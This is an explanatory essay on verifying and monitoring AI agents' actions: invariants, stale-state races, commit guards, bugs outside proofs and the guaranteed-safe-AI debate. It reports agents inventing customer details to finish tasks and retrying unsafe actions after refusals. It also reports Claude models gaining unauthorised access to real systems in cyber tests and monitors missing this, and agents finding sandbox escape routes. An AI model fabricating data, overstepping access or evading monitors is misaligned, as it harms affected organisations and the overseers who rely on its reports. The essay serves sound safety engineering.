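Lipton and Snyder proved in 1977 that if every point in the graph is an active program, the agent can get a right exactly when it already has it or when a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects it to a program that has the right. Searching for such a chain takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The result assumes that every program on the chain will help pass the right along. seL4's integrity theorem makes a similar worst-case assumption when it treats two components joined by a Grant channel as controlling each other.

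### One proof instead of 10²⁰ sequences

A decidable problem may still be too large to solve in practice. If an agent can choose among ten actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Checking them at a million per second would take about three million years.

A model checker explores a model's states, which can take less work than checking every sequence of actions separately because many sequences lead to the same state. Its running time for an LTL formula is proportional to the number of states and can double with each symbol added to the formula. But the number of states also doubles with each file that may be present or deleted, so sixty such files give more than 10¹⁸ states.

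Checking whether any sequence of permitted actions could destroy the thesis is a planning problem whose goal is the accident. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning in STRIPS, a simple language on which PDDL builds, is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. In the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, verified systems handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

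Proving an invariant avoids the need to search through sequences of actions. With ten actions, an engineer needs only ten proofs, one for each action, showing that if the invariant holds before the action, it also holds afterward. An SMT solver can often find these proofs automatically. If the invariant also holds at the start, then by induction it holds throughout a sequence of any length, including all 10²⁰ sequences of twenty actions.

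The difficulty is finding an invariant strong enough to support its own proof. Suppose the invariant I is "thesis.tex exists" and one of the ten actions, `run_jobs`, runs all scheduled jobs that are due. The proof for `run_jobs` fails because the thesis may exist while a scheduled job is about to delete it. The engineer can strengthen I to "thesis.tex exists and no scheduled job deletes it". The proof for `run_jobs` then succeeds, but the proof for `add_job` fails until that action rejects such jobs. The engineer can therefore use the failed proof to find where the system needs a check.

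When no such proof is available, a checker designer has four main ways to get a usable answer:

| Approach | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the language | Cedar has no general loops, which keeps its policies decidable | People can't express some rules |
| Over-approximate | Assume a script does everything its sandbox permits | The checker refuses harmless scripts |
| Bound the search | Examine every run of up to twenty steps | Longer runs remain unchecked |
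| Refuse when unsure | Treat a solver's timeout as a refusal | The agent has to find another way or ask Ana |

A bounded search is sound only if something also enforces the bound, for example by ending the session after twenty steps. Nothing enforces SaSh's limit on loops in this way.

### Safe steps and finished tasks

A checker that blocks every unsafe step may still leave the user with an unfinished task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In one setup, the models acted freely. In another, the same model also reviewed each proposed action against the company's policy and could reject it. This reviewer, which was a language model rather than a formal check, stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly.

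| Model and business | Safe and correct, no reviewer | Safe and correct, with reviewer | All correct, no reviewer | All correct, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Almost no tasks were both safe and correct even without the reviewer, so blocking didn't cause the low rates, though it did little to raise them.

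The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. Even with the reviewer, the researchers' auditing script flagged rule violations in nearly all the tasks the model completed there, so the reviewer must have missed many of them. Most of the violations the script counted involved invented customer details. In one case, a customer didn't want to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it.

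Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents invent such details because a monitor has blocked the proper route, but the agent in this example had no reviewer. They rate the evidence for the whole finding "Very Low", the bottom of a four-level scale, meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They give the same rating to seven of their nine main claims, including the one about translation accuracy. One person selected the 38 studies in their review, and a later check found ten eligible ones that the original search had missed.

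Reddy, Challaram and Basu (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026) got a much better result by using ordinary code instead of an AI reviewer. Four fixed checks tested each proposed change to an airline's records against the current database. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many runs. GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

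The checks raised success because the airline's tools otherwise carried out forbidden changes without an error message, which left the database wrong. When a check rejected a change and gave a reason, the agent could try something else. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from one check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. Another check was right only 5% of the times it blocked an action. The checks added little in a shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. They are also unsound in that an action goes ahead if its check crashes.

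The two studies measure different things. Reddy and colleagues count a task as successful if the final database is correct, even if the agent broke a rule along the way. Their result still shows that blocking can help an agent finish its task when the rule is exact and the refusal includes a reason.

*OSGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail on computer-use tasks with added hazards. The guardrail cut unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%, while safe completions stayed at 62.2%. It turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded. Agent-C, a system by Dantas and colleagues, steers the AI model towards a permitted call as the model writes it. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

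Even with perfect rules, checking steps one at a time can also let an agent make its task impossible to finish. Suppose the agent must send Alice a report and may send her only one message. If it sends the message without attaching the report, it breaks no rule, but no permitted step can then finish the task. Checking the whole plan could catch this mistake, because it can test whether the plan reaches its goal as well as whether each step is allowed.

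To be checked this way, the agent has to commit to a plan before it acts. Most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so they would have to either write plans with a branch for each possible result, as *Soteria* requires, or accept a check that covers only the next few steps.

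## When the model and the running system disagree

Even with a good model and a rule that captures exactly what Ana meant, a checker can approve an action that destroys her thesis. The state may change after the checker reads it, code that the proof doesn't cover may contain a bug, or the people who set up the machine may be wrong about how they configured it.

### Stale state

Ana's checker reads the disk, finds that `build` is an ordinary directory in /srv/shop, and approves `rm -r build/*`. Before the command runs, another program replaces `build` with a link to /home/ana. The shell and the kernel look up the name again and follow the link, so `rm` deletes her thesis. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use error. The checker's log still looks correct afterwards because it describes the directory that was there at the time of the check.

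Let s be the state that the checker read, and let E(s) be the set of all states that other programs could bring about before the action runs, including s itself. A sound check of action a has to establish:

> for every u in E(s) and every s′ such that (u, a, s′) is in T, R(u, a, s′) holds.

If any program may put a link at `build`, then E(s) contains a state in which the deletion destroys the thesis, so the checker has to reject the command. To allow it, an engineer must either make E(s) smaller or postpone the decision until the action runs.

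A file descriptor does part of this for files. The program doing the deletion opens `build`, checks the opened directory, and deletes the files through the same descriptor. The descriptor still refers to the original directory even if `build` is replaced. But it doesn't stop another program from moving the thesis into that directory between the check and the deletion.

When an agent works from screenshots, the desktop has plenty of time to change before the agent clicks. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Choosing the click takes the AI model most of that time. Freezing the whole desktop while the model runs would also stop every other program.

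Xu's remedy is to check the screen again just before the click. In less than a tenth of a second, a program compares the pixels around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows with what they were when the agent took its screenshot. The check stopped the click in all 180 trials in which Xu had changed the screen or its windows, with no false alarms. But it missed almost all changes to a web page that left every pixel the same. The screen can also still change in the very short time between the check and the click.

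### Which changes matter

Some changes to a system are dangerous, such as a new email that moves a button, while others are harmless, such as a clock advancing by a minute. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied how well a check can tell the two kinds apart, using 16 operations that an agent might carry out on a company's systems, such as restarting a job, deleting a stored file or giving someone access.

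Suppose an agent reads version 17 of a record, which says that a manager has approved access for a new colleague. Before the agent grants the access, someone changes the record, and it becomes version 18. If the change only added an audit note, the agent can still grant the access, but if the manager withdrew the approval, granting it would be wrong.

A commit guard is a condition that the database tests in the same step as the write, so nothing can change in between. The researchers compared several guards on a real database and triggered a change at the worst possible moment:

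| Protection | What it tests | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unsafe writes, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 45.5% |
| Separate check, then write | The safety conditions, a moment too early | 0% | 45.5% |
| Global guard | Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| Version guard | Whether the record the agent read has changed | 80% | 0% |
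| Condition guard | Whether the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

Zheng and colleagues fixed the mix in advance, with a harmless change in 1,600 of the 3,520 trials for each method, so these percentages don't show how often a stale state is harmless in practice. The trials do show that a version guard can stop a lot of legitimate work on a busy system. In other runs, 16 programs changed records at random times, and 70% of their changes were harmless. The agent finished safely in 33.5% of attempts with the version guard, compared with 77.8% with the condition guard.

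The separate check also did much better when changes were timed at random. It led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because few changes fell in the short gap between check and write. A separate check may therefore be good enough against accidents, but not against an attacker who can time a change to fall in that gap.

The condition guard also has a serious weakness, because it tests only the conditions somebody wrote down. The researchers tried five hazards outside those conditions, such as deleting a stored file just after another job had started to use it, and the condition guard missed all five in every trial. The version guard caught the three that altered the record itself, even though no one had specified those hazards in advance. The condition guard is the better choice when the designer is confident about the list of conditions. Otherwise, the version guard may be better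 despite its needless refusals.

Version guards also depend on who supplies the version number. In one setup, the guard used the number the AI model wrote in its request. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a wrong number in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes a harmful change then raised the record's version to that number, so the guard allowed the write. This made 14.7% of the model's decisions unsafe. When the program around the agent recorded the number itself, there were no unsafe writes.

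A refusal should include the reason. When the agents learned only that the version had changed, and reread the state from a copy that might be out of date, they retried the same unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. When they learned which condition had failed and its current value, they did so after 1.6%. These agents were small open models, so stronger ones may behave better in both cases.

### Locks, transactions and copies

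A lock makes other programs wait until the agent has finished with a record or file. It shrinks E(s) directly, but only if every program that could cause harm uses the same lock. Zheng and colleagues showed this with the stored file that another job starts to use. They first allowed the deletion only if no job was using the file. This worked if the other job had already registered its use, but failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped, because the database checked data from before the registration. When both programs had to lock the file first, none of 100 overlapping trials ended badly. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion.

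An agent that holds a lock while its AI model runs for several seconds blocks everyone else who needs that lock. It should take the lock only when it is ready to act, then repeat the check before acting.

A transaction groups several reads and writes so that they take effect together or not at all. At the strictest setting, called serializable, the database guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order. If two of them conflict, it cancels one, and the program has to retry. In the study, serializable transactions prevented the same unsafe writes as the condition guard. They took a median of 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the guard, but this difference is tiny compared with the time an AI model needs.

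Many databases also offer a weaker setting, snapshot isolation, in which each transaction reads from a fixed picture of the data. This keeps a transaction from seeing the data change partway through, but two transactions can still break a rule together. Suppose a database tracks two copies of Ana's thesis, and she requires at least one to exist. The agent sees both copies in its snapshot and deletes the first, while a cleanup program sees both in its own snapshot and deletes the second. Each deletion obeys the rule in the snapshot it started from, and neither changes the record the other changes, so the database accepts both and Ana has no copies left. A serializable database would have cancelled one of the deletions.

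Ordinary Linux file systems don't offer programs transactions that span several calls. For Ana's disk, it is therefore more practical to let the agent work on a copy and apply the changes afterwards, as the monitor built by Hempel and colleagues does. Only the agent changes the copy, and the checker can examine the actual result instead of a prediction. But the copy can be stale by the time the changes are applied. If Ana has edited the thesis in the meantime, applying the agent's older version would erase her edits. The program that applies the changes therefore needs a guard too, such as a test that each original file hasn't changed since the agent copied it.

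An action that affects something outside the machine can't be held in a copy of the system if the agent needs the reply. Some systems pair such an action with another that undoes it, such as a booking with its cancellation, and run the second if the task fails. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a letter that the recipient has already read.

A lost reply can also leave an agent with an outdated state. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may treat it as failed and send it again. Abrich's CommitJIT writes a "pending" entry to a log on disk before each step that changes data. After a crash, it checks the application to see which pending steps took effect and skips those.

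### Bugs outside the proof

Every proof about software stops somewhere. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined what happens at the edges of such proofs. A distributed system runs on several machines that have to keep their data consistent even when one of them crashes or the network loses a message. The researchers chose three with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

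| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment loses data |
| Specifications | 2 | A test compares the wrong value, so it can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool may accept an incorrect program |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the connecting code relied on a false assumption about the operating system. Verdi's server was written as if a single network read always returned a client's whole request, so it crashed when the system returned only part of one. The server also saved a full copy of its data after every 1,000 events. It emptied the old copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps left it with neither.

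One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. If a machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that collected the missing requests overflowed the stack. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. Their system recognises repeated requests and carries out each one only once, which matters if the request is a payment. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included the feature. A customer who expected the proof to rule out double payments would still have been wrong, and could have found this out only by reading the specification closely or running a test like this one.

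The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none, although these protocols are notoriously hard to implement and mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, also had no bugs in its connecting code. The study covered only three research prototypes, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern is encouraging for an assessor. The faulty parts typically had a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, so an assessor can feasibly concentrate testing there.

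The researchers built a set of tests for this purpose. They ran the connecting code without the verified part and simulated the worst behavior the operating system's rules permit. The network repeated and reordered messages, disk writes stopped halfway, and system calls failed for no apparent reason. To test the specifications, the researchers disabled parts of the program and checked whether verification then failed. Together, the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

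Crash tests have also found a bug in the verified file system FSCQ. Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, first studied 26 known crash bugs in Linux file systems. Nearly all needed at most three main operations on an empty disk, and in every case the crash came right after a call that saves changes to the disk. The researchers therefore wrote a tool that generates all such short sequences of operations within set limits. A second tool simulates a power failure after each save, lets the file system recover and checks whether everything saved before the failure is still there.

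This approach found 24 of the 26 known bugs and ten new ones in widely used Linux file systems, seven of which had been there since 2014. It also found a bug in FSCQ that lost data. If FSCQ's proof is right, the fault must be in the specification or in something the proof depends on, such as the Haskell software needed to run FSCQ. The tests don't cover crashes in the middle of an operation, and they can't create the conditions for some bugs, such as one that appeared only on a disk with 3,000 hard links.

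In Ana's checker, these results point to three pieces of ordinary code. One reads the disk to fill in the model's state, one turns the agent's output into a typed action, and one carries out the action after it passes. A mistake in any of them can make the checker fail, even if the proof about the rest is perfect.

### False assumptions about the set-up

People can also be wrong about the environment. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

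The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither side knew about it until Anthropic reviewed old test runs in July, although the earliest incident dates from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by then hadn't noticed anything either.

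No formal proof failed here, but a proof based on the test environment's description would not have helped. An engineer who modelled the environment from that description would have left out every transition that reaches an outside machine. A checker using that model would have treated the connections as harmless. Its reasoning would have been correct for the model, but the model would not have matched the running system.

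In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned.

The same false belief can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found they would have missed one of the incidents because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor for this kind of error needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as network logs. According to Anthropic's July report, checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped.

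Careful preparation doesn't rule out such errors. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months preparing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and that the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it also disclosed a set-up error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is still evidence of a large advance, but on a somewhat easier test than the institute had designed. A design review can't find mistakes that people make later, when they set up the network.

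Looking for such mistakes can be cheap. The AI Security Institute had AI agents, and people working with AI, try to get past the isolation of one of its computing environments. Both found a misconfiguration that let an agent reach data it wasn't permitted to use, and the institute has since fixed it. One model found the complete route for less than £150, and the whole project spent less than £1,000 on AI time. Having AI models read the source code was less efficient, because experienced engineers had to sort the important reports from the rest.

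### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor should first ask for a written list of every assumption behind the check, naming the person responsible for each. The seL4 Foundation publishes such a list for its kernel. If several organisations run the system together, each should confirm the list, because they may make different assumptions, as Anthropic and its partner did about the same connection.

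The next step is to test each assumption by trying to make it false, on the actual machine. After deployment, someone has to keep watching for signs that an assumption no longer holds:

| Assumption | Test before use | What to monitor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant changes between check and action | Force a change into the gap | Refusals by the commit guard |
| The model allows everything the software can do | Run conformance tests, as the SibylFS project did, on the installed versions | Updates, and results that the model didn't predict |
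| The code around the proof works | Send partial and repeated messages, make system calls fail, and simulate power cuts | Crashes, hangs and unexplained errors |
| The rule forbids what its author thinks it forbids | Break the rule on purpose and see whether the checker refuses | Harm caused by actions that passed |
| The proof tool rejects false claims | Give it a program with a known mistake | Changes to the tool and its libraries |
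| The agent has no other way out | Try to reach outside machines from inside its environment | Network logs that the agent can't alter |

Unpredicted results are especially easy to detect. The checker has already calculated every next state the model allows, so it can compare them with the state it finds after the action. If the real state isn't among them and no other program has interfered, the model is missing a transition, and the agent should stop until someone adds it.

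An assessor can't test every assumption this way. For example, no experiment could have ruled out the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. For such assumptions, the list should record who watches for new findings and how quickly the operator can switch to a replacement.

When an assumption turns out to be false, the operator has to recheck the earlier actions that passed because of it, which requires complete logs. Even with complete logs, a review can miss cases. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group of other runs that also had internet access, including the January run. A second search covered about 481 million records, 9.2 million of which Claude examined more closely, and found no other cases as serious as the four.

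## How software compares with the physical world

An engineer who finds a mistake in a file-system model can correct it and run more than 20,000 tests again within minutes. An engineer who models a kitchen for a robot can't, because each trial takes real time and a broken glass stays broken. The two settings differ in other ways too:

| Question | File system or firewall on Ana's machine | Kitchen where a robot works |
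|---|---|---|
| Can a checker read the full state? | Yes, if it has permission and other programs pause | No, because sensors miss hidden objects and measure the rest with some error |
| Are steps discrete? | Yes, in the model programmers use | No, objects move continuously |
| Can engineers repeat and reset trials cheaply? | Yes, from a saved copy | Rarely |
| Did someone write the rules down? | Yes, as code and partly in standards | Only the general laws of physics |
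| Who can change them? | Whoever updates the software or its settings | Nobody can change the laws, but anyone can move a chair |
| How fast do they drift? | Hardly at all between updates | The laws don't, but floors get wet and grippers wear out |

A kitchen is easier to model than software in one respect, because the laws of physics do not change, while Linux has changed even the number of symbolic links it will follow. A kitchen is hard to model because nobody has recorded its particulars, such as the friction of the floor or the weight of a pan.

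The middle column also assumes that Ana runs the software herself. She doesn't run the server behind her webmail, so for her purposes it is more like the kitchen than like her disk.

Steps in a computer are discrete because engineers made them so. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, but each circuit treats a range of low voltages as 0 and a range of high ones as 1, then outputs a clean value, so small errors disappear instead of adding up. Engineers can sometimes simplify physical surroundings too, for example by fencing off a factory robot or allowing only one train at a time on each section of track. Dalrymple and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft and self-driving car controllers, in settings they knew or could control.

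### Continuous motion and discrete switches

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches. Suppose a robot cart carries dishes across Ana's kitchen. In Drive mode, its speed v stays constant, and in Brake mode, its speed falls by b every second until it stops. The controller switches from Drive to Brake t seconds after a sensor detects an obstacle. The state consists of the cart's mode, position and speed. The cart must never touch the obstacle.

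The distance the cart needs is:

> v × t + v² / (2b)

A cart moving at 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, stops within 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres. If the sensor always detects obstacles at 0.5 metres, the engineer has a proof that the cart stops in time. But if someone spills water and the braking falls to 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 0.7 metres and hits the obstacle. The engineer can over-approximate by assuming the worse value from the start, but then the cart has to drive more slowly. That value has to come from measurements, and a floor with spilled oil could be worse than any floor the engineer measured.

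For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can always decide whether a bad state is reachable. Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved that the question is decidable if all the continuous variables are clocks running at the same rate. In 1995, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed that it becomes undecidable if even one variable can switch between two rates.

The proof uses the continuous variables as a computer's memory. A variable can store the whole number n as the value 1/2ⁿ, so halving the value adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters and a few simple instructions can simulate any program. The bad state is the one the system enters when the program finishes, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also solve Turing's halting problem.

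This theorem matters less for the cart than it might seem. If the variable is a position in metres, storing the number 60 requires a precision of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, much less than the width of a proton, and real noise would destroy the stored number. Growing uncertainty is the more common difficulty. If the cart's heading is wrong by one degree, it is 17 centimetres off course after ten metres. A verification tool has to track every position the cart might be in, and this set can spread until it includes an obstacle that the real cart would miss. An engineer can shrink the set with new sensor readings, but then the proof depends on the sensors.

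### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the best-studied cases. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about 2 GB, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

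In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks with a solver called Reluplex. Each network contains 300 units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each case is simple, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, which left few enough combinations to check. For one network, it proved that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn. It also found an input for which a network violated another property.

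The proofs cover every input in a continuous range, including ones that no tester would try. But they are only about a network's advice. Determining whether the aircraft would collide, which is what matters, also requires modeling the flight.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed an early prototype of collision-avoidance software together with a model of the aircraft's motion. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each instruction instantly and turns ideally, and a second aircraft that only flies straight. They still found collisions. The result shows that a system can fail physically even when the proofs about its software's outputs are correct. Because it concerns an early prototype, it doesn't show that any system in service is unsafe. If Bak and Tran had found no collisions, their proof would still not have covered wind, sensor errors or a second aircraft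 that turns.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for much more than aircraft. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics rank higher still. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand, and they propose that AI help to build those.

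In a 2023 paper on provably safe systems, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them already is.

Andrew Dickson replied to both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers formally verified its onboard software but proved nothing about the physical process of landing, or even about whether a faulty transistor would stop the computer. Dickson expects proofs about AI to be similarly limited, applying at best to rough approximations of the world over short periods. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects on similar grounds in *Formal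 Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality, which is partly unknown.

Nora Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove a rule about overheating, and it needs much less information about the starting conditions than an exact prediction would. This argument for over-approximation is logically correct, but the dispute is over whether anyone can find a bound that is both true and tight enough to be useful. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that someone can "risible" and asks for a demonstration.

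One of Ammann's own examples, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, shows the difficulty of modelling physical objects. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate. The researchers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the model is not sound, because nobody has proved a limit on how far the springs' behaviour can differ from the rubber's.

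The critics and advocates also disagree about DNA synthesis machines. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that such machines should require proof that a sequence is safe before making it. Hatfield-Dodds objects that predicting a sequence's effect on people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann proposes a cruder test, which checks only whether any protein that a virus produces could help it enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would need further rules for other harms, since DNA can encode toxins.

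In the same comments, Omohundro suggests instead that a safety board approve a list of sequences and the machine refuse everything else. That is much easier to verify, because it requires comparing two strings of letters rather than answering a question about biology. People make the biological judgement in advance, so new sequences have to wait for their approval.

Some of the disagreement is about what "guaranteed" means. Dickson understood the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that a specification can include probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on eliminating all failures. Ammann gives the example of a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a limit. Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can detect when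 the model has stopped matching the system.

Ammann also argues that guarantees that cover only a short time can be enough. In one design, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simpler one can bring it back to safety. Before each step, the checker confirms that the simpler controller could still take over afterwards. For the cart, this means checking that it can still brake in time. Software often has a better fallback, because a program can restore a saved copy of the disk, although this can't undo a sent email.

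Dickson also objected that AI would help with proofs but not soon enough with models and specifications. Evidence since then partly supports both Dickson and Ammann. AI agents wrote the proofs for the xv6 kernel, the kind of progress Ammann expected, but people still had to judge the specification and correct the model of the disk. Because xv6 is software, this success is little evidence of how quickly AI could produce a sound model of a kitchen.

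### What ARIA changed

ARIA originally planned for its programme to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' actions and give quantitative guarantees like those ARIA associates with nuclear power and passenger aviation. Ammann's archived programme page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible uses.

The programme has since changed its plans twice. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised AI. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so many of the necessary abilities would probably be developed soon without the programme's help. The money went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

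In 2026, the programme also dropped its planned second round of physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. According to Ammann's current programme page, the original plan assumed that companies might not release high-risk AI openly, which turned out to be wrong. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, according to the revised thesis, so Ammann now aims to make society more resilient. Eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents, are receiving £22 million. The programme let physical projects from the first round finish, and under the revised thesis it still plans to return to energy, transport and medical devices.

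In a call for cybersecurity proposals, Ammann argues that software is a special case. The call defines "pure cyber" operations as those that work by "sending bits through wires". Since code determines what those bits can do, the possible attacks are bounded and engineers could in principle describe them all. If they specified every permitted behaviour and proved that the code stays within it, there would be no vulnerabilities left for an attacker to find.

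### Where software meets hardware and people

That argument depends on the definition excluding physical side channels, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person. Misconfiguration connected Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests to the internet. According to the call, pure cyber accounts for an estimated 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even a complete solution would leave most of that cost.

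Physics enters through the hardware, as Rowhammer and timing channels show. Engineers can extend their proofs downwards from the source code to the machine code and the processor design, but Ammann notes that many processors' instructions are defined only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Below the design is a physical chip, which can wear out or have a manufacturing fault. At that point a guarantee has to become a probability. If Ana keeps her thesis on two disks, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is:

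> 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

A power surge could destroy both disks at once. No proof about the file system can establish that the disks fail independently, because that is an assumption about her house.

Some of an agent's actions affect people. Suppose the agent wants to email Ana's publisher to say that her book will be late, and her rule is that the publisher must not cancel the contract. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests modelling human behaviour through nondeterminism, which means allowing several possible responses without assigning them probabilities. If the model allows every response, including cancellation, the checker has to refuse every email to the publisher. If the model leaves out cancellation, the checker may approve an email that causes it.

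Large groups can be easier to model than individuals. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, and each one's use typically varies by 1 kilowatt, independently of the others. The total is 1,000 megawatts and typically varies by only about 1 megawatt. Ammann therefore considers electricity grids a good fit for formal guarantees, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. The grid calculation also fails when households' use isn't independent, such as when everyone switches on a kettle at half-time in the same football match.

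Ana's rule for the email needs to be about something the checker can examine, such as who receives the message or whether she has approved the exact text. A checker can also limit a payment to £50 and to a named shop, but whether the shop then sends the goods depends on people and lorries that aren't in the model.
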